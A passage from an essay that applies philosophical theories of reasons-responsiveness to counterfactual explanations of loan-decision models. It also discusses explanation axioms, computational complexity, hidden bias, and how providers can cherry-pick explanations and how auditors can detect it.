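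The capped model resembles Eric, the ticket buyer from Coates and Swenson who would refuse to pay $1,000 but would pay $1,001. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that someone equally inconsistent about the price of a concert ticket is not responsible for buying one, unless some story makes the pattern understandable. The bank might have such a story. If it sent everyone with an income above €55,000 to a different department for a better loan, it would make sense for this model to refuse them. The approvals need to form a pattern that an outsider can understand, but higher income doesn't always have to help.

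Asking for more counterfactuals won't necessarily expose the capped model. A diverse set might combine incomes of €52,000, €53,000 and €54,000 with various jobs and postcodes, and each combination would flip the decision. The fault is that the decision doesn't flip in a case where it should, and no list of successful flips includes such cases.

An agent's pattern of reactions doesn't become sensible just because she would react in more situations. McKenna credits this point to Fischer and Ravizza and illustrates it with Edwina, who would help Edward only if he were wearing a Yankees cap. If she would also help him when he had just been singing a Beatles song or smelled of garlic, her pattern would be no more sensible, because none of these things bears on whether he needs help.

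Fischer and Ravizza require a pattern only in how an agent recognises reasons. For reacting to reasons, they accept a single instance, because they hold that reactivity is "all of a piece". With people, we can often assess recognition separately. Thomas, for example, stayed in to watch a film but admits that he knew he should have gone to the airport. A loan model provides no such separate evidence, so any pattern has to show up in its scores and decisions. The principle also fails for computer programs. The capped model reacts to a raise of €12,000 but not to one of €30,000, and a programmer could produce it by adding a single line to the original. Even if the principle holds for people, we can't use it to infer from one flip that a model would react to other reasons.

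Without the principle, Mele's objection has more force. He argued that even in extreme cases of phobia or addiction, we can usually imagine some reason that would move the person, as a fire would move the agoraphobic Fred. Requiring only one reaction therefore rules out very little. A model equivalent to Fred would use the normal rule for postcode group 1 but, in group 0, approve only people who earn at least €1 million, however long they have been in their job. It would react to one sufficient reason, but hardly anyone would call it responsive to an applicant's ability to repay.

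McKenna proposes requiring more than one reaction, though not as wide a range as for recognition. He reports Mele's comment that it would be hard to specify how much weaker the standard for reactivity should be. McKenna suggests making it strong enough to deal with cases like Fred's, but doesn't say how many reactions that would take. Setting a minimum number would do little to rule out the millionaire model, since it also approves incomes of €2 million, €3 million and so on. Waller (2014), in *Revising Reasons Reactivity*, responds to Fred's case by separating weakly from strongly sufficient reasons. Another idea, which McKenna attributes to the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji, is to keep the reason the same and vary the agent's background beliefs. For a loan model, a tester could keep the income at €52,000 and vary the applicant's occupation, age and postcode.

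Someone can recognise reasons in most cases and still be unable to recognise them in the case being judged. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse his friends. He recognises that Jessica's pain is a reason not to slap her, and likewise for everyone except you, whose pain he cannot see as a reason. Todd and Tognazzini think he is not responsible for slapping you, because he could not have recognised the reason against it. If his overall pattern of recognising reasons counts as understandable, Fischer and Ravizza's account wrongly implies that he is responsible for slapping you. If it doesn't, the account wrongly implies that he is not responsible when he slaps Jessica, even though he recognises her pain as a reason not to.

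One possible repair is to say that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise all reasons of that type. Todd and Tognazzini find this plausible for people. If a friend sees why he shouldn't have broken a promise to Jim but claims not to see what was wrong with breaking one to Jill, we suspect he is being stubborn or dishonest. But they point out that the problem would return if Tony never recognised pain as a reason but recognised every other type of reason. They also consider requiring that the agent be able to recognise the reason actually present.

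Models can have blind spots like Tony's. A model that weighs income sensibly for employees might ignore it for the self-employed. If only a few of the test cases involve self-employed people, the model could still do well overall, and a self-employed applicant would learn little from its good record. A counterfactual explanation has an advantage over a general test here because it starts from the applicant's own data. If it shows that €12,000 more income would have flipped the decision, the model did not ignore income in this case.

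### Degrees of responsiveness and distance

The problem with the millionaire model is that it reacts only in situations far from the actual one. Coates and Swenson's measure of reactivity captures this because it depends on how close the nearest such reaction is. They use it to explain what it means for keeping the promise to have been harder for Marcia than for Thomas. Marcia's depression leaves her not wanting to do anything in a wide range of situations, so a lot would have to change before she got up. Thomas would have got up if he had felt slightly less lazy or if television had been duller that evening.

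A search for the nearest counterfactual accepts any flip, whereas Coates and Swenson count only those in which the agent acts on a sufficient reason. To get the equivalent for a model, one would restrict the search to changes that count in favour of approval:

distance to the nearest flip = smallest change of any kind that leads to approval

distance to the nearest reaction to a reason = smallest change that gives sufficient reason to approve, and leads to approval for that reason

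Every reaction to a reason is a flip, but many flips are not. Under the same distance measure, the nearest flip is therefore never further away than the nearest reaction to a reason, and it may be much closer. In the millionaire model, with summed distance and an income scale of €10,000, the applicant on €40,000 can flip the decision by moving to the other postcode, at a distance of 1. The nearest flip that gives the bank a reason requires €960,000 more income, at a distance of 96. Someone who looked only at the nearest flip would think this refusal was easy to reverse.

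This restriction differs from the usual one, which limits explanations to features that an applicant can change. Novak could change his surname, but a new surname would be no reason to lend to him. Not having defaulted would be a reason to approve an applicant, even though an applicant can't undo a past default.

Distance also varies between applicants when the model stays the same. Under the original scoring rule, someone in postcode group 0 with two years in the job and an income of €51,000 is €1,000 short, a distance of 0.1. A similar applicant on €20,000 is €32,000 short, a distance of 3.2. The model is no less responsive to reasons when it assesses the poorer applicant, but the case for refusing them is stronger. Marcia and Thomas ignore the same reason, so the difference in distance reflects a difference between them. Comparing models by distance therefore requires giving them the same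 application. For the applicant on €40,000, the nearest higher income to which the model reacts is at a distance of 1.2 under the original rule and 96 under the millionaire model.

Coates and Swenson also mean more by nearness than a sum of changes to recorded features. Two worlds are close, roughly, if the differences between them are minor or few. A world with one more blade of grass on somebody's lawn is very close to ours. But they deny that one can measure closeness by counting shared facts, and use Alvin Plantinga's example of Dan, who climbs El Capitan. A world in which Dan climbs it safely has a great many facts in common with one in which he slips and a local failure of gravity lifts him to the top. Yet the first world is plausibly closer to one in which he falls to his death, because no law of nature fails in either. A distance measure on a bank's data has no built-in way to account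 for this. If the data included age, a search could add three years to someone's time in the job without making them any older. The change might be small by the formula, but the result could describe a working life that makes no sense.

The size of the smallest change that would have altered a decision is also an incomplete measure of responsiveness. Coates and Swenson compare two people who rob convenience stores, 14-year-old Alexandra and 37-year-old Davis. Both would have refrained if they had noticed the security cameras, and a small change, perhaps a sign on the door, would have made them notice. They are equally reactive by this measure, but Coates and Swenson still think Alexandra is less responsible, because a normal 14-year-old recognises fewer moral reasons than an adult and applies them less consistently.

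They allow for such differences by treating receptivity as a matter of degree too. It can cover a wider or narrower range of reasons, and its pattern can make more or less sense. If Larry has little money, it is odd for him to think a ticket is too expensive at $1,000 but not at $500, though this is less absurd than Eric's attitude to prices. Like Alexandra and Davis, the capped and original loan models have the same distance to the nearest reaction. The two models differ only at higher incomes.

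### Two grounds for one refusal

A decision can have two grounds, each of which would have been enough on its own. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Suppose a bank's program refuses anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of their income, and also refuses anyone who lives in postcode group 0. If both rules apply to an applicant, lowering the repayments or changing the postcode alone won't flip the decision, because the other rule still applies. Someone who tests one change at a time might therefore conclude that neither the repayments nor the postcode affected the decision.

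A search that can change several features at once would find that lower repayments and the other postcode together lead to approval, but it would find nothing if it excluded postcodes. An investigator who suspects discrimination may change only the postcode, see the same refusal, and wrongly clear the program. A test that starts from a reason would do better here. It would begin with an applicant who can clearly afford the repayments, and the program's refusal of that person would expose the postcode rule.

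Something can contribute to a decision that would have been the same without it. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio explains how with a thought experiment about an army, which Franklin (2016) recounts in a review of her book *Causation and Free Will*. The army has far more perfect soldiers than it needs to win a war. No single soldier is necessary for the victory, but each one's presence contributes something that their absence would not. Franklin rejects most of Sartorio's views about causation, but he agrees that something can cause an effect that would have happened without it.

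Changing the inputs can't show whether the bank's program used both grounds to refuse this applicant. One version of the program might check both rules every time and refuse anyone who fails either. Another might check repayments first and stop as soon as an applicant fails, in which case it never applied the postcode rule to this person. The two versions give the same decision on every possible application, so they have the same counterfactual explanations. In the version that stops early, the postcode rule goes unused, like the idle chip in Jones's brain.

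Coates and Swenson discuss two murderers with identical motives, one of whom has a neuroscientist standing by to intervene if that murderer wavers. Stopping that murderer would take a much bigger change in the world, but Coates and Swenson consider the two equally blameworthy. When they measure how much would have to change for someone to act differently, they therefore ignore facts that are causally isolated from the act, like the idle neuroscientist. It is less clear whether to ignore an idle postcode rule in a bank's program, which would have refused a loan if the repayment check had not already done so. The repayment check is responsive, because lower repayments would have satisfied it, but if the mechanism is the whole program, the refusal would have stood. To explain this refusal, it makes sense to look at the check that ran. But the bank installed both rules, so anyone who wants to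 know whether its program treats applicants properly should consider both.

### Sartorio's challenge

Sartorio's main objection to Fischer and Ravizza's approach is that facts about other situations seem to have nothing to do with what produced an action. In her example, Frank shoots his enemy Furt out of revenge, but would not have done it if he had learned that Furt had five children who depended on him to survive. Insensitive Frank shoots his own enemy for similar reasons, but news of five children would not have stopped him. According to reasons-responsiveness theories, Frank acts freely and Insensitive Frank does not. Yet neither man heard anything about children, and the same motives seem to have led to both shootings. Many of these theorists also conclude from Frankfurt's cases that an agent's freedom depends only on how the action actually came about. It is then hard to see how Frank's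 hypothetical change of heart could be relevant.

The same question arises for loan models. The original model and the capped one do the same calculation for the applicant who earns €40,000, and both refuse the loan. They would treat the income differently if the applicant earned €70,000.

Sartorio's solution is to locate responsiveness in the actual causes of the action. She argues that people act on absences of reasons as well as on reasons. The absence of children who depended on Furt was one cause of Frank's choice, but the corresponding absence played no part in Insensitive Frank's choice. As Franklin reports her definition, agents are sensitive to reasons if they act partly because sufficient reasons to refrain are absent, for a wide enough range of such reasons. In *Replies to Critics* (2018), Sartorio gives the example of Ann, a careful driver who responds to the road ahead and also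 to the absence of an ambulance with its siren on. Sartorio means this to describe what is actually happening, beyond the fact that Ann would pull over if an ambulance came. In her view, counterfactuals matter only if they help determine what actually causes or explains the behaviour.

This idea fits loan models rather well. If an applicant has never defaulted, the bank's records represent that absence as a zero under "defaults", which the model uses to calculate the score. But if the records have no field for serious illness, the absence of illness can't have influenced the decision.

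For people, it is harder to say which absences count. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* objects that if absences can be causes, there are far too many of them. If someone stays home for the weekend because no interesting films are on, they equally stay home because no brutal intruders are driving them out, and there seems to be no principled way to exclude the intruders. Franklin also finds a gap in Sartorio's argument. Sartorio infers that the absence of children helped cause Frank's choice from the fact that he would have chosen differently if there had been children. But she has argued elsewhere that this kind of dependence is not enough for causation, and Franklin complains that she never explains which kinds would be.

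Sartorio replies to another critic that her view could hold even if absences are never causes, because it could use the philosopher Phil Dowe's notion of quasi-causation instead. Suppose an electrical fault causes a fire in a room without a sprinkler. In the closest worlds where the room has a sprinkler, the sprinkler stops the fire, so the missing sprinkler is relevant in a way that a missing stuffed animal is not. This fallback avoids treating absences as causes, but it again relies on a comparison with nearby worlds, although now to help explain why the actual fire happened.

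*Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* defends the original approach with David Lewis's account of causal explanation. Lewis requires an explanation to give only some information about an event's causal history, whereas a stricter view requires it to cite things that causally influenced the event. On Lewis's account, we can explain why a glass broke by saying that it was fragile, even if only the arrangement of its molecules caused it to break, because we learn that the molecules were arranged in some way that made the glass break easily. Likewise, someone who thinks that absences cause nothing can still explain the death of Flora's orchids by her failure to water them.

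To defend the claim that Frank's responsiveness helps explain his action, we need to link it to something that was part of the actual process. It isn't enough that his responsiveness lets us infer what he would have done in nearby worlds, because we can also infer from the idle chip what would have happened, and the chip doesn't help explain why Jones cheated. On this defence, the link is Frank's belief that Furt should be killed. Frank would have given up this belief if he had learned about the children. Insensitive Frank would have kept his despite any such news, as a patient with Capgras delusion keeps believing that an impostor has replaced a friend. If a mental state is partly defined by how it would interact with new evidence, the two men acted on different kinds of belief. We can identify this difference, which already existed when they fired, by considering how each would have responded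 to the news.

The reply depends on that view of beliefs. Sartorio could object that if two beliefs differ only in the effects they would have in other circumstances, calling them different states just restates the counterfactual. In *Actual Control*, Heering (2020) rejects the counterfactual approach. He agrees with its defenders that when someone responds to a reason, it is no accident that the action fits the reason. They take this to mean that the reason and the action occur together across a range of possible situations. He argues instead that it depends on whether the reason explains the action in the right way. On his view, an action can be a response to a reason even if one would have occurred without the other in other situations.

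We can inspect a loan model to check whether a counterfactual reveals anything about the process that led to the decision. In the original model, the weight given to income explains both why an extra €12,000 would have flipped the decision and why the actual €40,000 contributed only 2 of the 3 points needed. Because the same part of the model is responsible for both, the flip is informative about the refusal. The capped model refuses people on €70,000 because of an extra rule that had no effect on the applicant with €40,000. An applicant on €70,000 could reasonably complain about that rule, but it does not help explain why the applicant on €40,000 was turned down.

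## Necessary and sufficient conditions in counterfactual explanations

The applicant on €40,000 would have got the loan with an income of €52,000, but other people on €52,000 can still be refused. Someone on that income who has just started a job and lives in postcode group 0 scores 2.6 + 0 + 0 − 3 = −0.4, so the bank refuses them. How much a counterfactual explanation reveals about a model depends on whether it covers one case or all cases, and on whether it guarantees a different decision or describes only one way to get it.

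Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, divide explanations into those that give necessary reasons and those that give sufficient reasons. A necessary reason is something about the case without which the decision would have been different, as in "if it had not been hot, we would not have gone to the beach". A sufficient reason is something whose presence would have made the decision different, as in "if it had been hot, we would not have gone to the cinema". Either kind of explanation can be local, explaining one decision, or global, explaining when the model gives a certain decision. In this literature, a "reason" is just a set of feature values and need not count in favour of anything, so a star sign or a postcode can be one.

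### Five types of counterfactual

Amgoud and Cooper's example is a classifier that picks an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity.

| | Likes climbing | Likes reading | Likes skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

They identify five types of counterfactual explanation. In the table, E stands for the feature values that the explanation mentions. "Sceptical" explanations come with a guarantee that "credulous" ones lack.

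| Type | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Without E, no case gets this decision | Without heat, nobody goes to the beach |
| Sceptical necessary reason (local) | Replacing E in this case with any other values changes the decision | For a climber on a mild day: the mild weather, or the liking for climbing |
| Global sufficient reason | With E, no case gets this decision | Heat rules out the cinema, and so does freezing weather together with a liking for skiing |
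| Sceptical sufficient reason (local) | The same, with E made up only of values that this case lacks | For a reader on a freezing day: heat |
| Credulous sufficient reason (local) | Putting E into this case and leaving the rest alone changes the decision | For the same reader: heat, or a liking for skiing |

On a freezing day, the classifier sends a friend who likes reading to the cinema. If this friend had liked skiing, the classifier would have picked the mountain, so a liking for skiing is a credulous sufficient reason for picking the mountain. But on a mild day, the classifier sends even skiers to the cinema. On a hot day, it never picks the cinema, whatever the friend likes.

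Amgoud and Cooper prove that every credulous reason is a global sufficient reason minus the values the case already has. The full condition here is "freezing and likes skiing", but the explanation includes only skiing because it was already freezing. Similarly, "an income of €52,000" is short for that income together with two years in the job and postcode group 0.

### Nine axioms and their conflicts

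Amgoud and Cooper derive the five types from nine axioms, which are properties that one might want from a program that produces counterfactual explanations.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Success | Every case gets at least one explanation |
| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Cases with the same decision get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only values that the case has |
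| Coreness | An explanation contains only values shared by all cases with that decision |
| Sceptical validity | Any case that differs from this one in exactly the explanation's values gets a different decision |
| Novelty | An explanation contains only values that the case lacks |
| Strong validity | No case with the explanation's values gets the original decision |
| Weak validity | Putting the explanation's values into this case changes the decision |

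No program can satisfy all nine, and Amgoud and Cooper list seven impossible combinations. One is success, feasibility and sceptical validity, because a program can't always find something in the case itself whose replacement guarantees a different decision. For the reader on a freezing day, replacing the freezing weather with heat leads to the beach, but replacing it with mild weather still leads to the cinema. Replacing the liking for reading, or both values at once, doesn't guarantee a change either.

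A program also cannot always give everyone with the same decision the same non-empty explanation built from values they all have. For example, the classifier picks the cinema for a reader on a freezing day and for a skier on a mild day, but these two cases have no values in common.

A third conflict is between success, novelty and strong validity. Suppose a program accepts a form when the answers to two yes-or-no questions match. Someone who answered yes twice would have been rejected if they had changed just one answer to no. But a no to either question doesn't rule out acceptance, since two noes also match. So no explanation that names only new answers can guarantee rejection.

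Credulous sufficient reasons avoid these conflicts. They exist for every case unless the model treats all cases alike, so they are attractive to anyone who has to explain every decision. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods, including DiCE and the search of Wachter and colleagues, produce only this type. These methods differ only in which credulous reasons they select, such as those that change the fewest features or those closest to the original case. The exceptions include two methods from Amgoud's earlier work, which produce global necessary reasons.

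### What a credulous reason supports

A credulous reason supports the claim that this change would have been enough in this case, but not the claim that the model generally responds to the changed factor, which also depends on other cases. An extra €12,000 of income is the applicant's credulous reason under both the original loan model and the capped one, which also refuses anyone who earns more than €55,000. The two models differ in their sceptical reasons. Under the original model, an income of €60,000 is enough for anyone, since 0.05 × 60 is 3. Under the capped model, no income is enough for everyone, because even €55,000, the highest income it accepts, leaves a new employee in postcode group 0 with a score of −0.25.

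A good model need not provide sceptical reasons, though. A sensible lender might refuse someone who earns €60,000 but has enormous debts. If a model takes debts into account properly, there might be no income that guarantees approval, and this would be a strength of the model.

A credulous reason also doesn't show that the model never uses a factor that the explanation leaves unchanged. Wachter and colleagues warn against making this inference about race. A credulous reason does show that the model depends on each changed feature in at least one case, provided the decision would not have flipped if that feature had kept its old value.

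Amgoud and Cooper suggest that necessary reasons, where they exist, suit people best because they are short. Someone who learns that the beach depended on the heat doesn't need a list of all the other temperatures. But when features are numerical, necessary reasons can be scarce and odd. The loan applicant's refusal has only one, the postcode. A different income could be lower, and a different time in the job could be shorter, so changing either doesn't guarantee approval. The postcode group has only two possible values, so changing it always puts the applicant in the favoured group. If the bank had recorded ten districts and favoured only one, the refusal would have no necessary reason.

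### Sets that fix a decision and sets that flip it

A decision can also be explained by what was enough to settle it, rather than by what would have changed it. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) study classifiers with yes-or-no features. They look for sets of an applicant's characteristics that guarantee the decision whatever the rest of the application contains, but would no longer do so if any characteristic were removed. They call these sets "sufficient reasons", meaning sufficient for the actual decision. Amgoud and Cooper use "sufficient" to mean sufficient for a different decision, so "fixing set" is a clearer name for Darwiche and Hirth's sets.

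In one of their examples, a college admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and also meet at least one further condition: they have applied before, have good grades or have work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are poor. The college admits him, and his admission has two fixing sets:

- passing the exam and having applied before
- passing the exam and having work experience

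The sets whose change would flip the decision are different. Failing the exam would have kept Greg out. So would having neither applied before nor had work experience, but lacking only one of these would have made no difference. His flipping sets are therefore the exam alone, and the earlier application together with the work experience.

The two kinds of set determine each other. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, prove that a fixing set contains at least one member of every flipping set and no superfluous members, and that the same is true with the two kinds swapped. If a set contained no member of some flipping set, all the members of that flipping set could still change and reverse the decision, so the first set would not fix the decision. The proof builds on work from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems, and it covers any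 model that can be written out in logic.

With a complete list of flipping sets, we can therefore work out everything that was enough to settle a decision. An incomplete list can mislead. A program that changes as few features as possible would show Greg only that he needed to pass the exam. He might conclude that passing was enough, although the college rejects some people who pass.

In the first loan model, changing income, time in the job or postcode alone can reverse the applicant's refusal, so the only fixing set contains all three. Darwiche and Hirth say a decision was made "because" of certain features only when those features form its single fixing set. By their standard, the bank refused the applicant because of income, time in the job and postcode together.

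Darwiche and Hirth use fixing sets to test decisions for bias. The test requires a list of protected features, which are those that should play no part in the decision. A decision is biased if changing only protected features would reverse it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every one of its fixing sets contains at least one protected feature.

In another of their examples, a college requires good grades and at least one of the following: a pass in the entrance exam, being male, or coming from a rich town. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich town. His admission has two fixing sets, one containing his grades and sex and the other his grades and home town. Both contain a protected feature, so the decision is biased. An auditor who changed only Bob's sex or only his home town would see no difference, because the other feature would still get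 him in. This is another case of overdetermination, which the auditor could detect from the fixing sets.

An unbiased decision can also show that a classifier is biased. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town. Her grades and exam result were enough to admit her, so the decision was unbiased. But her grades and home town would also have been enough, and home town is a protected feature. Darwiche and Hirth prove that if any fixing set contains a protected feature, the classifier makes a biased decision about somebody. That person could be Nancy, who has good grades but failed the exam and doesn't come from a rich town. The college rejects her but admits Heather, who differs from her only in home town. The test covers only features that the model receives, and somebody still has to decide which of them the model should ignore.

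### The cost of a guarantee

Running the model once on the altered case is enough to check a claimed flip. A claim about all cases is harder to check because a single exception makes it false, and 30 yes-or-no features allow more than a billion cases. Amgoud and Cooper find this difference for classifiers written as logical formulas. The time needed to check a credulous reason grows linearly with the number of features, while checking a global or sceptical sufficient reason belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method.

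The difficulty of finding these sets also depends on the type of model, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) summarises the known results. An algorithm can efficiently find the smallest flipping set for a decision tree, which reaches its decision through a series of simple questions. For a neural network this is NP-hard, so no known method remains practical in the worst case as the problem grows. Finding the smallest fixing set is NP-hard even for decision trees, and is thought to be harder still for neural networks. Forests of many trees are also difficult.

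Guarantees are therefore most practical for simple models. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that an efficient method can find all the flipping sets for decision trees. Finding a fixing set from which nothing can be dropped is also practical if it needn't be the smallest. Darwiche and Hirth's method works quickly on any classifier already converted into a suitable logical circuit, even if a decision has an enormous number of fixing sets, but the conversion is the difficult step.

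For neural networks, researchers rely on approximation. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) replaces a large network with a much smaller one, built so that a fixing set for the small network also holds for the original. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) calculate cautious bounds on how far a network's output could move, and discard features that provably can't change the decision within those bounds. They have to consider features jointly, because two features that are irrelevant alone can still reverse the decision together, like Bob's sex and home town. With this method they produced the first such explanations for a ResNet, an image-recognition network too large for exact methods, on a standard set of small pictures.

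These explanations hold only if the other pixels change by no more than a set amount. A comparable guarantee for the loan applicant might cover incomes within €1,000 of the actual one. It would not cover applicants earning €70,000, so it could not be used to distinguish the capped model from the original.

Another way to save effort is to accept a high probability instead of certainty. A set of features might then count as fixing a decision if the decision stays the same in, say, 95% of cases that share those features. But according to Bassan and colleagues, Arenas and colleagues showed in 2022 that finding such a set for a single decision, with no superfluous features, is NP-hard even for decision trees. Part of the difficulty is that fixing more features can make the decision less certain. Suppose a bank refuses 90% of applicants but approves most of those with high incomes. If a refused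 applicant has a high income, fixing that feature lowers the probability of refusal from 90% to below 50%.

This problem disappears when we average over all cases, because fixing more features never lowers the average. Bassan and colleagues prove that if a fixed dataset stands in for the whole population, one can then efficiently find a set of features from which none can be dropped, even for a neural network. So it can be easier to get a guarantee about a model's average behaviour than about a decision on one person. But an average can hide a flaw like that of the model that ignores income only for the self-employed.

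### The equation behind the instances

Flipping sets show which features matter to a decision, but not how the model combines them. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, argue that an explanation needs an equation as well as counterfactuals. In their example, a bank refuses Mr Jones a loan on an income of $32,000 but would have approved it on $35,000. Income might have no effect until it reaches $35,000, or $34,000 might be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. The counterfactual is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how much each feature counts, the shape of its effect or how it interacts with the others. They add that no physicist would accept a list of such instances as a substitute for the governing equations.

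For the first loan model, the equation is the scoring rule, in which the favoured postcode adds as much to the score as €14,000 of income. None of the applicant's three one-feature counterfactuals reveals this. For more complex models, White and d'Avila Garcez propose CLEAR, a method that fits an equation to the model's behaviour around one case and then checks it against actual counterfactuals. In one test, a neural network gave a person a 26% probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's status to married raised this to 57%, while the fitted equation predicted 61%. Readers can use this difference to judge how far to trust the equation.

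Such an equation is still local, so one fitted around the applicant on €40,000 could be very accurate there and miss the cap at €55,000. White and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge that an accurate equation may also be too complicated for most bank customers. Some purposes don't require an equation, since a single flip is enough to show that a model used an applicant's race.

White and d'Avila Garcez base their argument on the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causal explanation. For Woodward, one variable directly causes another if some change to the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. By this definition, a counterfactual that alters one feature always identifies a cause of the model's output. If several features must change together to change the output, the group is a cause and each necessary feature is part of it. Counterfactual explanations therefore give people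 true causal information about the model, but not about what makes borrowers repay.

Counterfactual explanations don't reliably identify every cause of a decision. A search for the smallest change that would reverse the decision can leave out a feature that would reverse it only after a larger change, even though Woodward's definition counts that feature as a cause regardless of the size of the change. This matters little to someone who wants advice, but someone deciding whether to contest a loan refusal on grounds of race needs to know whether race was a cause, alone or in combination with, say, income. A lender could serve both purposes by providing a short list of achievable changes and a separate, searchable list of every cause. For a model with many features, the second list could take too much computing to produce.

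### True explanations that hide a bias

*Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) gives an example of what an applicant can miss without the full list of counterfactual explanations. A woman who earns €50,000 asks why a bank refused her a loan, and the bank answers that she would have got it if she earned €100,000. That is true, but she would also have got it on her actual salary if she had been a man.

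Asher and colleagues distinguish three ways a counterfactual explanation is incomplete. It leaves out the background conditions it depends on. It doesn't list everything that leads to the same decision in general. And it may leave out other changes that would have flipped the decision for the same person, which is how the bank's answer hides the role of the woman's sex.

Missing background conditions can matter too. An income of €100,000 would have secured the loan, but not if the applicant also had a conviction for serious financial fraud. If a court had then overturned the conviction and the applicant had received a medal, the loan would again have been approved. Asher and colleagues count how often the decision flips as one adds such details, and treat a low count as a sign that an explanation of one case will extend to others. A high count can make a model hard to explain, but it isn't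 necessarily a fault, since each flip in the fraud example is a sensible response to a new reason.

To deal with hidden bias, they propose that an explanation must both resolve what puzzled the person who asked for it and include a counterfactual that reveals each prejudicial factor affecting that person. The bank would have to tell the woman that a man with her salary would have got the loan. The requirement applies only to counterfactuals within a chosen distance of the actual case, so it again depends on the distance measure. The applicant also cannot easily check whether the bank has complied, because she sees only the counterfactuals it sends her.

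## How a provider can choose or engineer misleading counterfactuals

A bank can hide the role of sex or postcode in its decisions in two ways. It can leave its model alone and pick, from the many true counterfactual explanations of a refusal, one that doesn't mention the sensitive feature. Or it can train the model so that the usual search programs produce harmless-looking explanations without the bank having to select them. Either way, every explanation the bank sends out can be true, but people are likely to conclude wrongly that sex or postcode had nothing to do with the decision.

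Fairwashing is the use of explanations to make a model look fairer than it is. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) traces its formal study to Aïvodji and colleagues, who in 2019 described how to build a stand-in model that makes nearly the same predictions as an unfair one but yields fair-looking explanations. A provider who uses counterfactual explanations doesn't need a stand-in, because the real model already yields many explanations to choose from.

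### Picking a convenient explanation

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns and colleagues imagine that Alice asks Bob why his model refused her a loan. Bob tells her she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. Two years later, after a raise, she applies again and gets the loan, so the explanation was true and useful. But she would also have got the loan the first time if she had been a man. Bob had said he prefers explanations that change few features, and by that standard he should have told her about gender, which requires only one change.

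Their definition of cherry-picking generalises this case. A provider's specification consists of the models it considers, the search methods it runs on them, and a utility function, which is a rule for scoring explanations, such as "the fewer changed features, the better". The utility function ranks all the explanations the methods return for an applicant, with a fixed way to break ties, and an explanation is cherry-picked if it is not ranked first. Many search methods use random numbers determined by a starting number called the seed. A different seed can produce a different explanation, so Hinns and colleagues count each seed as a separate method.

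This definition holds providers only to their own standard. If a bank announces in advance that it will never mention features an applicant can't change, it isn't cherry-picking when it leaves out gender, however little the applicant learns. Hinns and colleagues assume that the specification is sound and let each field decide what counts as sound.

A dishonest provider can also choose the standard for the best explanation after seeing the candidates. One of their examples is a woman of 30 who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. One explanation changes her income to €28,000 and her gender to male. Another changes her income to €26,000, her job to a permanent one and her age to 31. If the standard is to change as few features as possible, the explanation that includes gender ranks first. If the standard is straight-line distance, with each numerical feature scaled to run from 0 to 1, the explanation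 without gender ranks first, with a distance of 1.025 compared with 1.044. The provider can therefore announce the distance standard, report the explanation that omits gender and claim that it is the best one.

Hinns and colleagues call this omittance, because the provider omits the rule that guided the choice. The bank with the invented loan model could do the same when choosing its income scale. With a scale of €10,000, the nearest counterfactual changes the postcode, and with €15,000, it raises the income. The bank would be at fault for choosing the scale after seeing these results, but an auditor who sees only the €15,000 scale would have no grounds to object to it.

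### What an auditor can detect

To find out how visible cherry-picking is, Hinns and colleagues tried it on the Adult data set of US census records, which is used to predict who earns over $50,000. Bob's model is a random forest, and he searches for counterfactuals with a simple variant of DiCE. It replaces the values of randomly chosen features with those of other people in the training data, starting with one feature and adding more until the decision flips. He runs it with ten seeds per person and avoids reporting any explanation that changes sex, relationship or marital status. Alice, now the auditor, has his code, seeds and stated rule.

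Whether she catches Bob depends on the rule he claims to follow. If he claims to report the closest counterfactual, she reruns the search on the first ten people and finds closer ones that he left out. If he claims to report the one with the fewest changes, she finds no discrepancy in the same ten cases, because many explanations tie at one or two changes and Bob can usually avoid the sensitive features without breaking his rule. Under this rule, he had to report a worse explanation for 8 of the first 100 people. At that rate, an auditor who checks ten people at random will find no discrepancy about 40% of the time.

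Alice has what Hinns and colleagues call full procedural access. This lets an auditor check that the stated procedure produces the reported explanations, but not whether the provider tried anything else first.

An auditor with only partial access, who lacks the seeds or the model itself, for example, has to judge whether the explanations look like they came from an honest run. Hinns and colleagues tested how well the usual quality measures help with this. They varied the seed of the model 50 times and the seed of the search 50 times. Each time, they ran the search once with all features open to change and once with the sensitive ones barred, and averaged the results over 500 people. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the barred runs changed fewer features on average, although one would expect them to give worse explanations.

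An exhaustive search could never produce that result, because an unrestricted search can also find every explanation that avoids the sensitive features. This variant of DiCE can produce it because it stops at the first flip it finds, and barring some features can steer it away from pointless changes. The experiment covers only one data set and one type of model, but most practical search methods also don't check every possibility, and the differences between DiCE variants were even larger than those between seeds. A slightly worse average is therefore weak evidence that a provider is cherry-picking, and a good average gives no reason to believe the provider is honest.

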